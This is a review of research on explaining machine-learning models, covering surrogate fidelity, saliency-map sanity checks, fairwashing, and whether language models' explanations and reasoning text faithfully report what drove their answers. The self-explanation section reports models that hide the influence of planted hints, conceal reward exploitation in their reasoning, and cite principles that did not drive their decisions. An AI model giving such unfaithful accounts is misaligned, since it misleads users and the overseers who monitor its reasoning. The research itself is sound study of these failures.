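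The simplified network, with only four dimensions, made almost the same predictions as the original on new strings whose patterns of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On strings with new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified network often gave a different answer. Someone who studied only the simplified network would therefore underestimate the original's ability. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the simplification kept coarse information, such as whether the depth is odd or even, but lost finer details that the network needs for strings with new patterns.

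By contrast, another simplification would have led an engineer who relied on it to overestimate the network. The second layer normally spreads its attention over several brackets, but the researchers made it attend only to the one with the highest score. This version matched the original well except on strings nested more than ten deep, where it was slightly more accurate.

The researchers also trained larger networks to predict the next character of Java code and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The original and simplified networks again agreed less often on the unfamiliar languages. The gap was largest when the researchers simplified a component that seems to copy words from earlier in the code. The two networks then agreed on 75% of the characters in repeated words in Java, but on as few as 61% in an unfamiliar language. Agreement did not clearly differ for Java code with deeper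 nesting, perhaps because other clues in human-written code also indicate which bracket comes next.

These networks are tiny by current standards, and the researchers simplified one component at a time, so the size of the effect in large language models is uncertain. But the same cause could easily arise there. A feature that varies little in the sample may still matter elsewhere, and a method that keeps only the largest variations will discard it. Fitting the simplification to more varied data might help, but only for the kinds of variation that someone thought to include. The bank would face the same problem if it tested its income rule at branches with no customers from the excluded postcode, where agreement would be 100%.

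### Using a simple model in the first place

Rudin argues that, because surrogates make errors, organisations should use models that people can read for high-stakes decisions and stop explaining models that they cannot. If an explanation matches the model in 90% of cases, a user who cannot tell which 10% it gets wrong has reason to doubt it in every case. A simple model that makes the decisions itself avoids this problem. If the bank actually decided by the rule "approve incomes above 40,000", the 30 higher earners in the postcode would get their loans, and the rule would no longer misdescribe how the bank decides.

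Dropping a condition because of the penalty λ makes a surrogate less faithful to the model it explains, whereas in a model that makes its own decisions it may make the predictions less accurate. The bank can measure that loss of accuracy by comparing the predictions with actual repayments.

How much accuracy a simple model costs is therefore central to the argument. Rudin holds that the cost is often negligible for tables of meaningful features, such as income or age. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. A learning algorithm called CORELS produced a list of three rules that predicts an arrest within two years for

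- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

The list and COMPAS had similar rates of correct and false predictions on data from Broward County, Florida. The organisers of a 2018 credit-scoring competition asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but Rudin reports that models people could read directly performed just as well.

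Rudin also offers a general reason to expect this. If many different models predict a finite dataset almost equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. The conjecture is plausible, but it does not guarantee that a given task has a simple model or that anyone can find it. Rudin acknowledges that the search can be computationally hard and take expert time, and that companies have little incentive to sell a model that customers could copy from a page. Counting pixels is not a useful measure of simplicity for images, so Rudin recommends networks that compare parts of a picture with typical examples, such as the head of a particular bird. The argument for simple models is weakest for tasks like translation or programming, where no rule list performs nearly as well as a large language model.

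Ribeiro and colleagues defend methods that can explain any model, partly because they let people compare models of different kinds and find the bad ones. They deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background and showed its predictions to 27 people. After these people saw LIME's explanations, the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25. Rudin accepts that explanations can help in this way, and says that an explanation would have revealed that a medical network had learned to read the word "portable" on X-ray images. An incomplete explanation can therefore reveal a fault, but failing to find one this way is only weak evidence that the model has none.

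Rudin proposes that regulators forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. It does not assume that a good interpretable model always exists, and it would let the bank's customers see how much accuracy the black box adds.

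## Why a convincing heatmap may not reflect the model

People often judge a heatmap by how it looks because, unlike a surrogate, it makes no predictions that they can compare with the model's. But a heatmap can look right and have little to do with the model, or look wrong and describe the model accurately.

### Four combinations of model and method

Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a dog on a lawn. It may have recognised the dog, or it may have learned to associate grass with dogs because most dogs in its training photographs stood on grass. The heatmap may or may not show accurately which of these the classifier relied on. Dembinsky and colleagues set out the four possible combinations in the VXAI review.

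| Classifier relies on | Heatmap method | Heatmap marks | Mistake of a reader who judges by appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Accurate | Dog | None |
| Dog | Inaccurate | Lawn | Distrusts a sound classifier |
| Lawn | Accurate | Lawn | Distrusts an accurate heatmap |
| Lawn | Inaccurate | Dog | Trusts a flawed classifier and a false heatmap |

The reader sees only what the heatmap marks, and each picture appears in two rows. In the third row, the heatmap looks wrong because the classifier's reason is wrong. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) warns that plausibility metrics judge such explanations unfairly.

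The table is a simplification, since an inaccurate method can produce any heatmap, including the correct one by luck. Many models also rely on both good and bad clues. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) found that several image classifiers relied mainly on relevant concepts, but that a significant share of the explanations combined relevant and spurious ones. An accurate heatmap of such a classifier would mark both the dog and the lawn.

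A heatmap's plausibility is more informative once we know the heatmap is faithful to the model. In *VisFIS* (2022), models that answer questions about images were more often right when their explanations were plausible, provided the explanations were also highly faithful. For unfaithful explanations, the link was weaker or absent. Readers therefore need a test of fidelity that does not depend on how the heatmap looks.

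### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test of whether a heatmap depends on the model at all. Whatever a network has learned is stored in its weights, so a heatmap that describes what it learned should change when random numbers replace them. The parameter randomisation test works as follows:

1. Compute the heatmap of an image with the trained network.
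2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers.
3. Compute the heatmap of the same image again and measure its similarity to the first.
4. Continue with the next layer down until the whole network is random.

The researchers scrambled Inception v3, an image classifier, in 17 stages and also tested smaller networks that recognised handwritten digits or clothing. One of their similarity measures was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two heatmaps rank the pixels in the same order and near 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

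Two methods, the plain gradient and Grad-CAM, passed because their heatmaps changed substantially. The plain gradient measures how strongly the output reacts to a tiny change in each pixel. Grad-CAM marks the regions where activity in the network's last convolutional layer supports the predicted class. The heatmaps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM barely changed, even when every weight was random. Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient that discards negative values as it passes back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies its results by those of Grad-CAM. These two methods could not help an engineer find a fault in what the network had learned, because their heatmaps looked almost the same when it had learned nothing.

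The results for integrated gradients and "gradient times input" depended on how the researchers compared the heatmaps. In the heatmap for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline was still recognisable after several stages of scrambling the model's weights. But the random weights had changed which pixels counted for the prediction and which against it. When the researchers took these signs into account, the rank correlation fell to zero almost at once. Both methods multiply a measure of sensitivity by the pixel's value, so the original picture remains visible in the heatmap whatever the weights are. For example, a black background has the value zero and therefore scores zero, which leaves the outline of a digit or shirt visible.

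Adebayo and colleagues also trained new networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the network's answer, much as a reader would expect from a working network.

### Why an edge detector draws a similar picture

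An edge detector marks places where an image's brightness changes sharply. It involves no classifier and no training, yet Adebayo and colleagues found that its output strikingly resembled the heatmaps of some explanation methods, especially guided backpropagation. People expect the evidence for "dog" to be where the dog's outline is, so they can easily mistake the outline for an explanation of the classifier's decision.

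The researchers traced the resemblance to the way image networks process their input. They analysed a network with one layer, which slides a small filter across the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. A single row of eight pixels is enough to show the effect:

1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5

Suppose the filter has the random weights 0.5, −0.8 and 0.1. Where it covers three equal pixels, the result is −0.2 or −1.0, which the network sets to zero. Where it covers 1, 5 and 5, the result is −3.0, which also becomes zero. Only where it covers 1, 1 and 5 is the result positive:

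0.5 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.2

The output therefore reacts only to the third, fourth and fifth pixels, with gradients of 0.5, −0.8 and 0.1. A heatmap of these gradients marks the edge between dark and bright, although the network has learned nothing. Other weights may give the flat areas a nonzero gradient, but it is the same throughout each area, so the edge usually still stands out.

Adebayo and colleagues only suggest that something similar happens in deeper networks. They also cite a theoretical analysis by Nie and colleagues, which found that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image. That would explain why the scrambling changed its heatmaps less than those of the plain gradient.

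### Objections to the randomisation test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the randomization test, which checks whether a heatmap changes when the model's weights are scrambled, can contradict other tests of fidelity. They blurred the regions that each heatmap ranked highest and measured how far the classifier's output fell. Guided backpropagation did substantially better on this measure than the plain gradient and integrated gradients, but worse on the randomization test.

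One is that the test rewards noise. SSIM, a common measure of image similarity, contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two heatmaps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C is a small constant. Two unrelated patterns of random dots have a covariance near zero, so their similarity is close to the minimum. A program that drew random dots would therefore get an excellent score. The plain gradients of deep networks resemble noise, which probably helped them pass.

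The other reason is that a partly scrambled network keeps some of its behaviour. If the lower layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the lake cannot affect the output, so an accurate heatmap leaves it unmarked both before and after the upper layers are scrambled. Strong signals also tend to stay influential. If one group of units is ten times as active as another of the same size, random weights give the weaker group the larger contribution only about 3% of the time, by the formula of Binder and colleagues. In networks with skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged, the outputs before and after scrambling a layer were clearly correlated, so an accurate heatmap should stay similar too.

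Binder and colleagues accepted that changing the model should change the explanation. But they concluded that the test should be only pass or fail, because among methods that pass, the one whose heatmap changes most is not necessarily the best.

The result of a sanity check also depends on the images. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) put two objects in each image and trained networks on tasks where only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the check because it marked that object for the trained networks but not for a random one. In a photograph with a single object, the edges and the true evidence may largely coincide, which would make the heatmaps for trained and random networks look alike.

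The test was still in use in 2026, when *FedXCrop* applied it to a crop disease classifier, using 40 images of apple plants. The paper compared Grad-CAM with SmoothGrad, which adds noise to copies of an image and averages their heatmaps. The table gives the rank correlation with the original heatmap.

| Layers scrambled, from the top | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.39 | 0.75 |
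| Last feature block as well | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Four more blocks | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

SmoothGrad's highest-scoring pixel fell on a diseased spot more often than Grad-CAM's, so it was the more plausible method by that measure. But its heatmap hardly changed when the classifier lost what it had learned about diseases. *FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails the test and that its success at locating disease needs careful interpretation. Binder and colleagues' objection also applies here, because the lower layers were still intact when the correlation was high.

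The test result can also depend on the similarity measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), an image classifier produced heatmaps as part of its own computation. The heatmaps from before and after complete scrambling had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which looks like a clear failure by that measure, but the overlap between their top tenth of image patches was only 0.109, about what chance would produce. Cosine similarity is high for almost any two smooth heatmaps without negative scores. For example, the scores (5, 6, 5, 6) and (6, 5, 6, 5) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, although they rank the patches in opposite ways.

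Other recent work has adapted to these problems. *Playing the network backward* (2026) omits SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' objections, while *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats the test as a complementary diagnostic. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls such checks necessary but not sufficient. This is reasonable when the whole network is randomized and the similarity measure suits the heatmaps. Under those conditions, a method that still produces the same heatmap cannot be describing what the network learned, but a different heatmap may still be noise.

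### Deletion and insertion

Deletion and insertion tests leave the trained model intact and change the image. Deletion replaces the highest-ranked pixels first, for instance with black or a blurred copy, and records how the predicted probability of the class changes. Insertion starts from the black or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, define the scores as

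deletion = (1/n) × Σ_q φ(image with the top share q replaced)

insertion = (1/n) × Σ_q φ(image with the bottom share q replaced)

where φ is the probability of the class and n is the number of shares tested. A good heatmap has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

Suppose the classifier relies on the lawn to recognise dogs. The table shows how the probability of "dog" might fall as someone deletes pixels in the order given by each of two heatmaps.

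| Heatmap marks | 0% deleted | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Dog | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.58 |

The heatmap of the lawn looks wrong but gets the better score, because the score depends on what the classifier does, not on what people expect.

However, deletion creates images unlike any in the training data. If the probability falls after someone blacks out part of a photograph, the classifier may have lost its evidence, or it may be reacting to the unfamiliar black shape. The replacement also matters, since painting a dark region black changes little. Zhang and McMillan cite Nieradzik and colleagues, who showed that such artificial images can distort the ranking of explanation methods and proposed subtler changes that keep the images more realistic.

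An older remedy is to retrain the classifier. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) describes a test by Hooker and colleagues that removes the highest-ranked pixels from the training images and trains a new classifier on them. If the heatmaps marked important information, accuracy should drop sharply. Retraining gets the new classifier accustomed to images with missing parts, but it is not the model that the heatmaps were supposed to explain. If the original relied on the lawn, a new classifier trained without the lawn might learn to recognise the dog and stay accurate.

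Zhang and McMillan found a further weakness when they built a method that searches directly for the heatmap with the best insertion score. The method achieved the highest insertion scores on every type of network they tested, but its heatmaps were noisy and fragmented, and the optimisation could even produce the intended prediction from an all-black image.

To see whether the restored pixels worked through the same internal computation as the full image, they switched off the channels (groups of units that detect the same pattern) that had done most to support the original prediction. They removed one channel at a time until the probability had fallen by half, then repeated the insertion test without these channels and calculated

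ρ = insertion score without the channels / normal insertion score

A low ρ means that the restored pixels depend on the original computation. For the optimised heatmaps on two convolutional networks, ρ was about 0.79 to 0.82, so roughly 80% of the score remained. The pixels had produced the prediction largely through a different computation. When the researchers required the search to keep internal activity close to that of the original image, much more of the score depended on the original channels. They had optimised the first heatmaps for the test, so the experiment shows that a misleading heatmap can do well on it, but not how often ordinary methods produce one.

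### Models with planted reasons

Some tests use a model that researchers have built to work in a known way. Training a network on data with a planted clue leaves some doubt about whether the network learned the clue. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, avoid this doubt by setting the weights of small networks by hand, so that each network displays one kind of behaviour.

One of these networks lets a feature cancel the effect of another, as when a fever-reducing drug makes a patient's normal temperature less reassuring. In another, a value of zero is important information, as a heart rate of zero is decisive for a medical prediction. Gradient times input gives such a feature no credit because it multiplies the gradient by the feature's value. A third includes inputs that raise the scores of all possible answers equally. These inputs cannot affect the network's answer, so giving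 them any credit is a mistake.

The benchmark also revealed a discrepancy in how a popular software library implemented an attribution method. If a method fails on one of these networks, the failure shows which kind of behaviour it handles badly. Success is weaker evidence, because large networks combine many such behaviours.

Researchers have also tested whether explanations reveal accidental cues, which predict the right answer in the training data for irrelevant reasons. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* summarises two such tests from before 2025. Adebayo and colleagues found that explanations revealed the cue only some of the time in five image classification tasks. Sun and colleagues tested six explanation methods on a classifier for enlarged hearts in chest X-rays and found that only two were highly sensitive to a known cue.

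When a model's reasons are known, they can also be used to test fidelity metrics. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, trained decision trees on synthetic images of circles, squares and crosses. They explained each output by the pixels the tree had checked to reach it. They considered this explanation perfect, so a sound fidelity metric should have given it a perfect score. None of the four metrics they tested did, and the best deviated by 30%.

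They concluded that these metrics were not reliable enough for real use. But part of the deviation may come from their reference explanation. They weighted each pixel by how well it had separated the training examples, which is not necessarily how much it affects a particular output. Decision trees also check isolated pixels all over the image, whereas image networks usually respond to local patterns.

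In *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, Kamalov (2026) studied models that predict whether people with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's disease within 36 months. Kamalov took complete records from 307 people, hid the results of up to four costly kinds of test, such as brain scans and spinal fluid analysis, and gave the model substitutes. The hidden tests should have received no credit in the attributions, because they had contributed no information about the patient. Instead, they received 12% to 23% of the total, depending on how the model handled the gaps, and 28% to 45% when all four were missing.

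A doctor could therefore read that a scan influenced the prediction when nobody had performed the scan. The attribution may still be faithful in a narrow sense, since the model did process the substitute value. But unless the explanation labels the value as a substitute, the doctor will take it for a fact about the patient.

### Convincing explanations of wrong predictions

A heatmap may make a classifier's answer look well founded even when it is wrong. In *Explanations considered harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) call the resulting over-reliance the "white box paradox". Jin and colleagues examined whether choosing explanation methods by their plausibility makes this more common.

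The researchers trained five networks, which differed only in their random starting weights, to grade brain tumours from MRI scans. The networks were right 89% of the time on average. The researchers tested each network on 74 scans, giving 370 cases, and applied 16 heatmap methods to these cases. They measured plausibility as the share of the marked features that fell inside the tumour outline drawn by people. They counted an explanation as misleading if its plausibility was high, the network gave the true grade a low probability, and the gap between the two was large enough.

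Across the 16 methods, higher average plausibility correlated strongly with a higher percentage of misleading explanations. Someone who chose a method for its plausibility would therefore tend to get convincing explanations of wrong predictions more often.

Part of this result follows from arithmetic. At 89% accuracy, about 39 of the 370 predictions are wrong. If a method produces convincing heatmaps for 30% of predictions, regardless of whether they are right, about 12 of the wrong ones will look convincing. At 60%, about 23 will. A method could avoid this by producing convincing heatmaps mainly for right predictions, but the methods in the experiment evidently did not favor right predictions enough.

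An explanation that is misleading in this sense can still be faithful to the model. A network may base its prediction on the tumour and still give it the wrong grade, in which case a heatmap of the tumour is both accurate and misleading. Jin and colleagues therefore treat fidelity and avoiding misleading explanations as separate aims. The five methods that had scored best for fidelity showed the same tendency, though five are too few for a statistical test. Two of the five, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, had failed the randomisation test in 2018, so the choice of fidelity test matters.

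Jin and colleagues also compared twelve of the methods on a second task, detecting knee lesions, where the networks were right only 70% of the time. The explanations were less plausible on this task, and a method's plausibility on one task correlated only moderately with its plausibility on the other. Plausibility depends on the classifier as well as the explanation method, so the most plausible method on one task may not be the most plausible on another.

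### Explanations built to mislead

Misleading explanations can also be produced on purpose. Zhang and McMillan cite studies in which changes too small to notice in an image greatly altered the heatmap but not the classifier's answer. With surrogates, many different simple models may imitate the same complex one almost equally well, so an organisation can pick one that leaves out an embarrassing reason, such as race or another protected attribute.

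Aïvodji and colleagues, whose work Jin and colleagues summarise, showed that an automated search can produce explanations that hide a black box's use of unfair features, which they called fairwashing. Jin and colleagues note that such explanations can still agree closely with the model. Features that correlate with the protected attribute make this easier, because they can replace it in the surrogate. The bank's income rule would be a crude example of fairwashing if the bank had chosen it to conceal the postcode exception, and its 97% agreement with the model would make it look trustworthy.

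According to Jin and colleagues, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) gave 47 law students misleading explanations of an unfair model for bail decisions, and the explanations increased the students' trust in the model. The study is small, and experienced judges may react differently. But legal knowledge alone cannot reveal an attribute that the explanation leaves out, so judges would have the same difficulty unless they could examine the model itself.

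An auditor who can query the model has better options, such as changing only an applicant's postcode, which would show that the bank's model uses it. If the model uses a stand-in for a protected attribute instead of the attribute itself, changing the attribute will have no effect, so the auditor also needs to compare outcomes between groups.

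## Language models' explanations of their own answers

A language model asked why it recommended refusing a loan will write a fluent reason within seconds. It writes this self-explanation word by word, like any other text, and the explanation can be as wrong about the model as a bad surrogate model. Readers may still trust it as they would a loan officer's account of a decision, because the model seems to be the only possible source of the real reason.

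### Why training produces plausible accounts

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of mostly human writing. People who explain refused loans usually mention income or debt, so a model asked to explain a refusal tends to mention them too, whether or not they determined its answer. Developers then train the model on people's ratings of its answers, so it learns to write the kind people prefer. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, attribute the plausibility of self-explanations to both stages of training. The raters cannot see the model's computation, so they can reward an explanation for being clear and convincing, but not for describing the model accurately. Models also tend to agree with their users, and Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that this makes people more likely to accept the models' explanations.

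Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-CTRL* that models give unfaithful explanations because training usually scores each output separately. An explanation is faithful only if it fits the model's behaviour elsewhere. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct how it handles requests that encourage discrimination, it wrote that it would not respond to them, but it then complied with a request to argue that non-Western thinkers should be ignored. Ordinary training misses this conflict because it does not compare the two outputs.

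A model rewarded for plausible explanations of its own answers may still give mostly true ones. For example, if it decides loan applications by income and writes that it does, its explanation is both plausible and true. But it would receive the same reward for a false explanation that was equally plausible.

### Explanations written before and after the answer

A language model produces each word based on all the text before it, so an explanation written after an answer cannot have influenced that answer. Text written before the answer, called reasoning text or a chain of thought, can influence it. Developers train "reasoning models" to write a lot of this text, which makes their answers more accurate.

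Reasoning text can be unfaithful because the answer does not depend on it or because it leaves out something that influenced the answer. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) calls avoiding the first failure causal faithfulness and avoiding the second explanatory faithfulness. Agarwal and colleagues describe a 2023 test of dependence in which Lanham and colleagues cut the text short or inserted mistakes. If the answer stayed the same, it probably did not depend on the removed or altered text. But a text can pass this test and still leave out an important influence. For example, when a user suggests an answer, the model may write an argument for it that never mentions the suggestion, even if the model's answer depends on that argument.

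*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) uses an analogy to explain how a text can be necessary for an answer without describing how the model reached it. A person is solving a problem on a whiteboard but loses their memory every ten seconds, with time to add only one word before each loss. The words would let the person continue, but they would leave out most of the person's thinking and might include abbreviations that no one else could read.

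Their other example is a program that calculates the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, using all the earlier terms to calculate each new one. The program needs the earlier terms, but they do not show the formula. It would work just as well if it stored 11, 11, 12, 15 and 24 and subtracted 10 from each before every calculation, but the stored numbers would mislead anyone who read them. The example proves that working notes can help produce the right result and still mislead a reader. Experiments are needed to find out how often a language model's reasoning text does this.

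### Tests with planted hints

Researchers often test self-explanations by adding something to the prompt that could bias the model's answer, then checking whether the explanation mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues introduced biases such as example questions whose right answer was always the first option. The models' answers shifted towards the first option, but their written reasoning gave other reasons. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the problem with a question about whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" is plausible. With the options in one order, the model answered that the sentence was plausible because throw-ins are common in football. When the options were swapped, it answered that the sentence was implausible because midfielders like Silva do not usually take throw-ins. Each reason sounds sensible alone,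 but neither mentions the order of the options.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) applied the method to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions, including a person's opinion, an answer in the metadata and information obtained unethically. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, they checked whether its reasoning text acknowledged the hint's influence. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet's text did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Texts that did not acknowledge the influence were longer on average than those that did, so a longer explanation was not a sign of a more complete one. When further training taught models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning text mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

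Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights, some of them released in early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each of six types of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about 29% of the runs with a hint. The reasoning text acknowledged the hint in anywhere from 39.7% of these cases (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). The low figures from 2025 therefore do not hold for reasoning models in general. A model's family and training method predicted the rate better than its size did.

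A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in their answers. A simpler possible explanation is that final answers are shorter and nobody had asked the models to mention hints. In either case, a user who sees only the final answer misses most of the acknowledgements.

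These percentages also depend on who or what decides whether a text acknowledges a hint. Young found that three automatic methods gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases, so differences of that size between studies may come from the scoring. Incomplete reasoning text can still be useful for monitoring, as Baker and colleagues argue in work that Young cites, because a monitor needs signs of bad behaviour rather than a perfect description of the computation.

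Hint tests also become less informative as models improve, because a model that ignores the hints leaves researchers with no influenced answers to examine. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) investigate odd behaviour in real conversations instead of planting hints. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a short function could return. It did so in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". The names had misled the model, although it could have worked out the range from the arithmetic. Attributing the mistake to the arithmetic would have sounded more natural, but it would not have predicted the effect of renaming the parameters.

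### Whether readers can follow reasoning text

Even if a reasoning text is complete, people may misread it. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which earlier sentence influenced a later one. They used texts that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written while solving 15 school maths problems. To find the real influences, they deleted one earlier sentence, kept the others, and had the model write the later sentence again. If its meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it. They turned off random sampling so only the deletion could cause a difference, and discarded borderline changes.

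The 80 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, each answered 50 questions. Each question showed the reasoning text up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences, exactly one of which had influenced the target. As a hint, it also showed how the target changed without that sentence. Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The best participant scored 48% and the worst 12%. Scientific training, experience with AI and time spent on a question made no significant difference.

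Participants were often wrong even when many of them agreed. On 25 of the questions, at least half of them chose the same sentence. Levy and colleagues report in their results section that these choices were right 40% of the time, which corresponds to 10 of the 25 questions, but their abstract gives 42%. Participants also scored much higher on texts by DeepSeek-R1 (37.8%) than on those by Qwen3-32B (20.9%, which is worse than guessing).

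One question shows why the task is hard. In the problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The influential sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model began by considering what to find first. A reader might well choose the earlier sentence that repeats the facts of the problem, but deleting that sentence had no effect, probably because the model could still read the facts in the problem itself.

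The deletion test therefore detects influences on what the model writes next, but those influences may change only the order or phrasing of the solution. A participant could answer this question incorrectly and still understand that the model multiplied 3 by 3 by 60. The experiment is strong evidence that people cannot see how one sentence leads to another in these texts, but weaker evidence that they misunderstand how the model solved the problem.

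### Normalised simulatability gain

The best evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from tests of simulatability, which is how well an observer given the explanation can predict the model's outputs. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of test. In forward simulation, the observer sees an input and its explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the observer also sees the output and predicts the model's output for a changed input.

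In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) used counterfactual simulation to test 18 language models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. The models answered yes-or-no questions about cases from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The researchers paired each case with another that differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age and cholesterol, which gave 7,000 pairs. Five other language models then predicted the tested model's answer to the second case, once with and once without its explanation of its first answer.

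To compare results across different starting points, Mayne and colleagues defined the normalised simulatability gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises prediction accuracy from 70% to 79%, the NSG is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30. Wrong predictions fall from 30 in 100 to 21 in 100, a 30% reduction. This is a net figure, so the explanation may, for example, have corrected 12 predictions and spoiled 3 others. An NSG of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no net benefit, and a negative value means the explanations made prediction worse.

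All 18 models had a positive NSG, from 11.0% to 36.5%. The results held with different predictors and prompts, and when reasoning text replaced the explanations addressed to the user. But average NSG varied by subject, from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found that self-explanations also helped human participants predict a model's answers, although the size of the benefit depended on how the researchers had changed the questions.

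Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable because language models can answer the same question differently when asked again. Herrewijnen and colleagues criticise faithfulness tests for ignoring this variation. Mayne and colleagues estimated its effect by asking two models the same questions repeatedly. An observer who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have reached an NSG of 77.8%, while the model's explanations achieved 35.6%. Randomness therefore accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

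Explanations misled all five predictors in about 6% to 9% of cases for the larger and newer models, and in up to 15.1% for the smallest. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The principle sounded reasonable, but it did not describe how the model had decided.

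### What better predictions do and do not show

A positive NSG shows that an explanation contains information that helps predict how the model's answers vary between similar cases. But the information need not be specific to the model. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with an explanation from a model in another family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | NSG with own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation | Difference in points |
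|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

(Some differences do not match the columns exactly because of rounding.) Self-explanations were better in every family, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have access to information about themselves that an outside observer lacks. However, the replacement explanations still provided 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of the benefit seems to come from reasons that many models share, such as the importance of chest pain in diagnosing heart disease.

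The small advantage that remains does not prove introspection either. The other model was explaining its own answer, which it may have reached by different criteria. A model's explanations and decisions also come from the same parameters, so both may reflect the same tendencies even if the explanation does not draw on the computation behind that answer. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour and compared them with models trained on identical data about another model. Both predicted equally well, so in that experiment enough examples could make up for an outsider's lack of any inside access.

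Good predictions also do not show that the model followed the steps in its explanation, just as a surrogate can match a model's outputs while using different factors. Forward simulation is especially weak evidence, because a persuasive argument can lead any reader to the model's answer. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, gave one model's reasoning text to other models after removing any explicit statement of the answer. On medical calculations, the share of matching answers rose from 25% to as much as 66%, and some of these answers were wrong. In a small study, 15 researchers also tended to prefer the texts that produced more agreement. Such a text may convey an argument very well without showing how the first model reached its answer.

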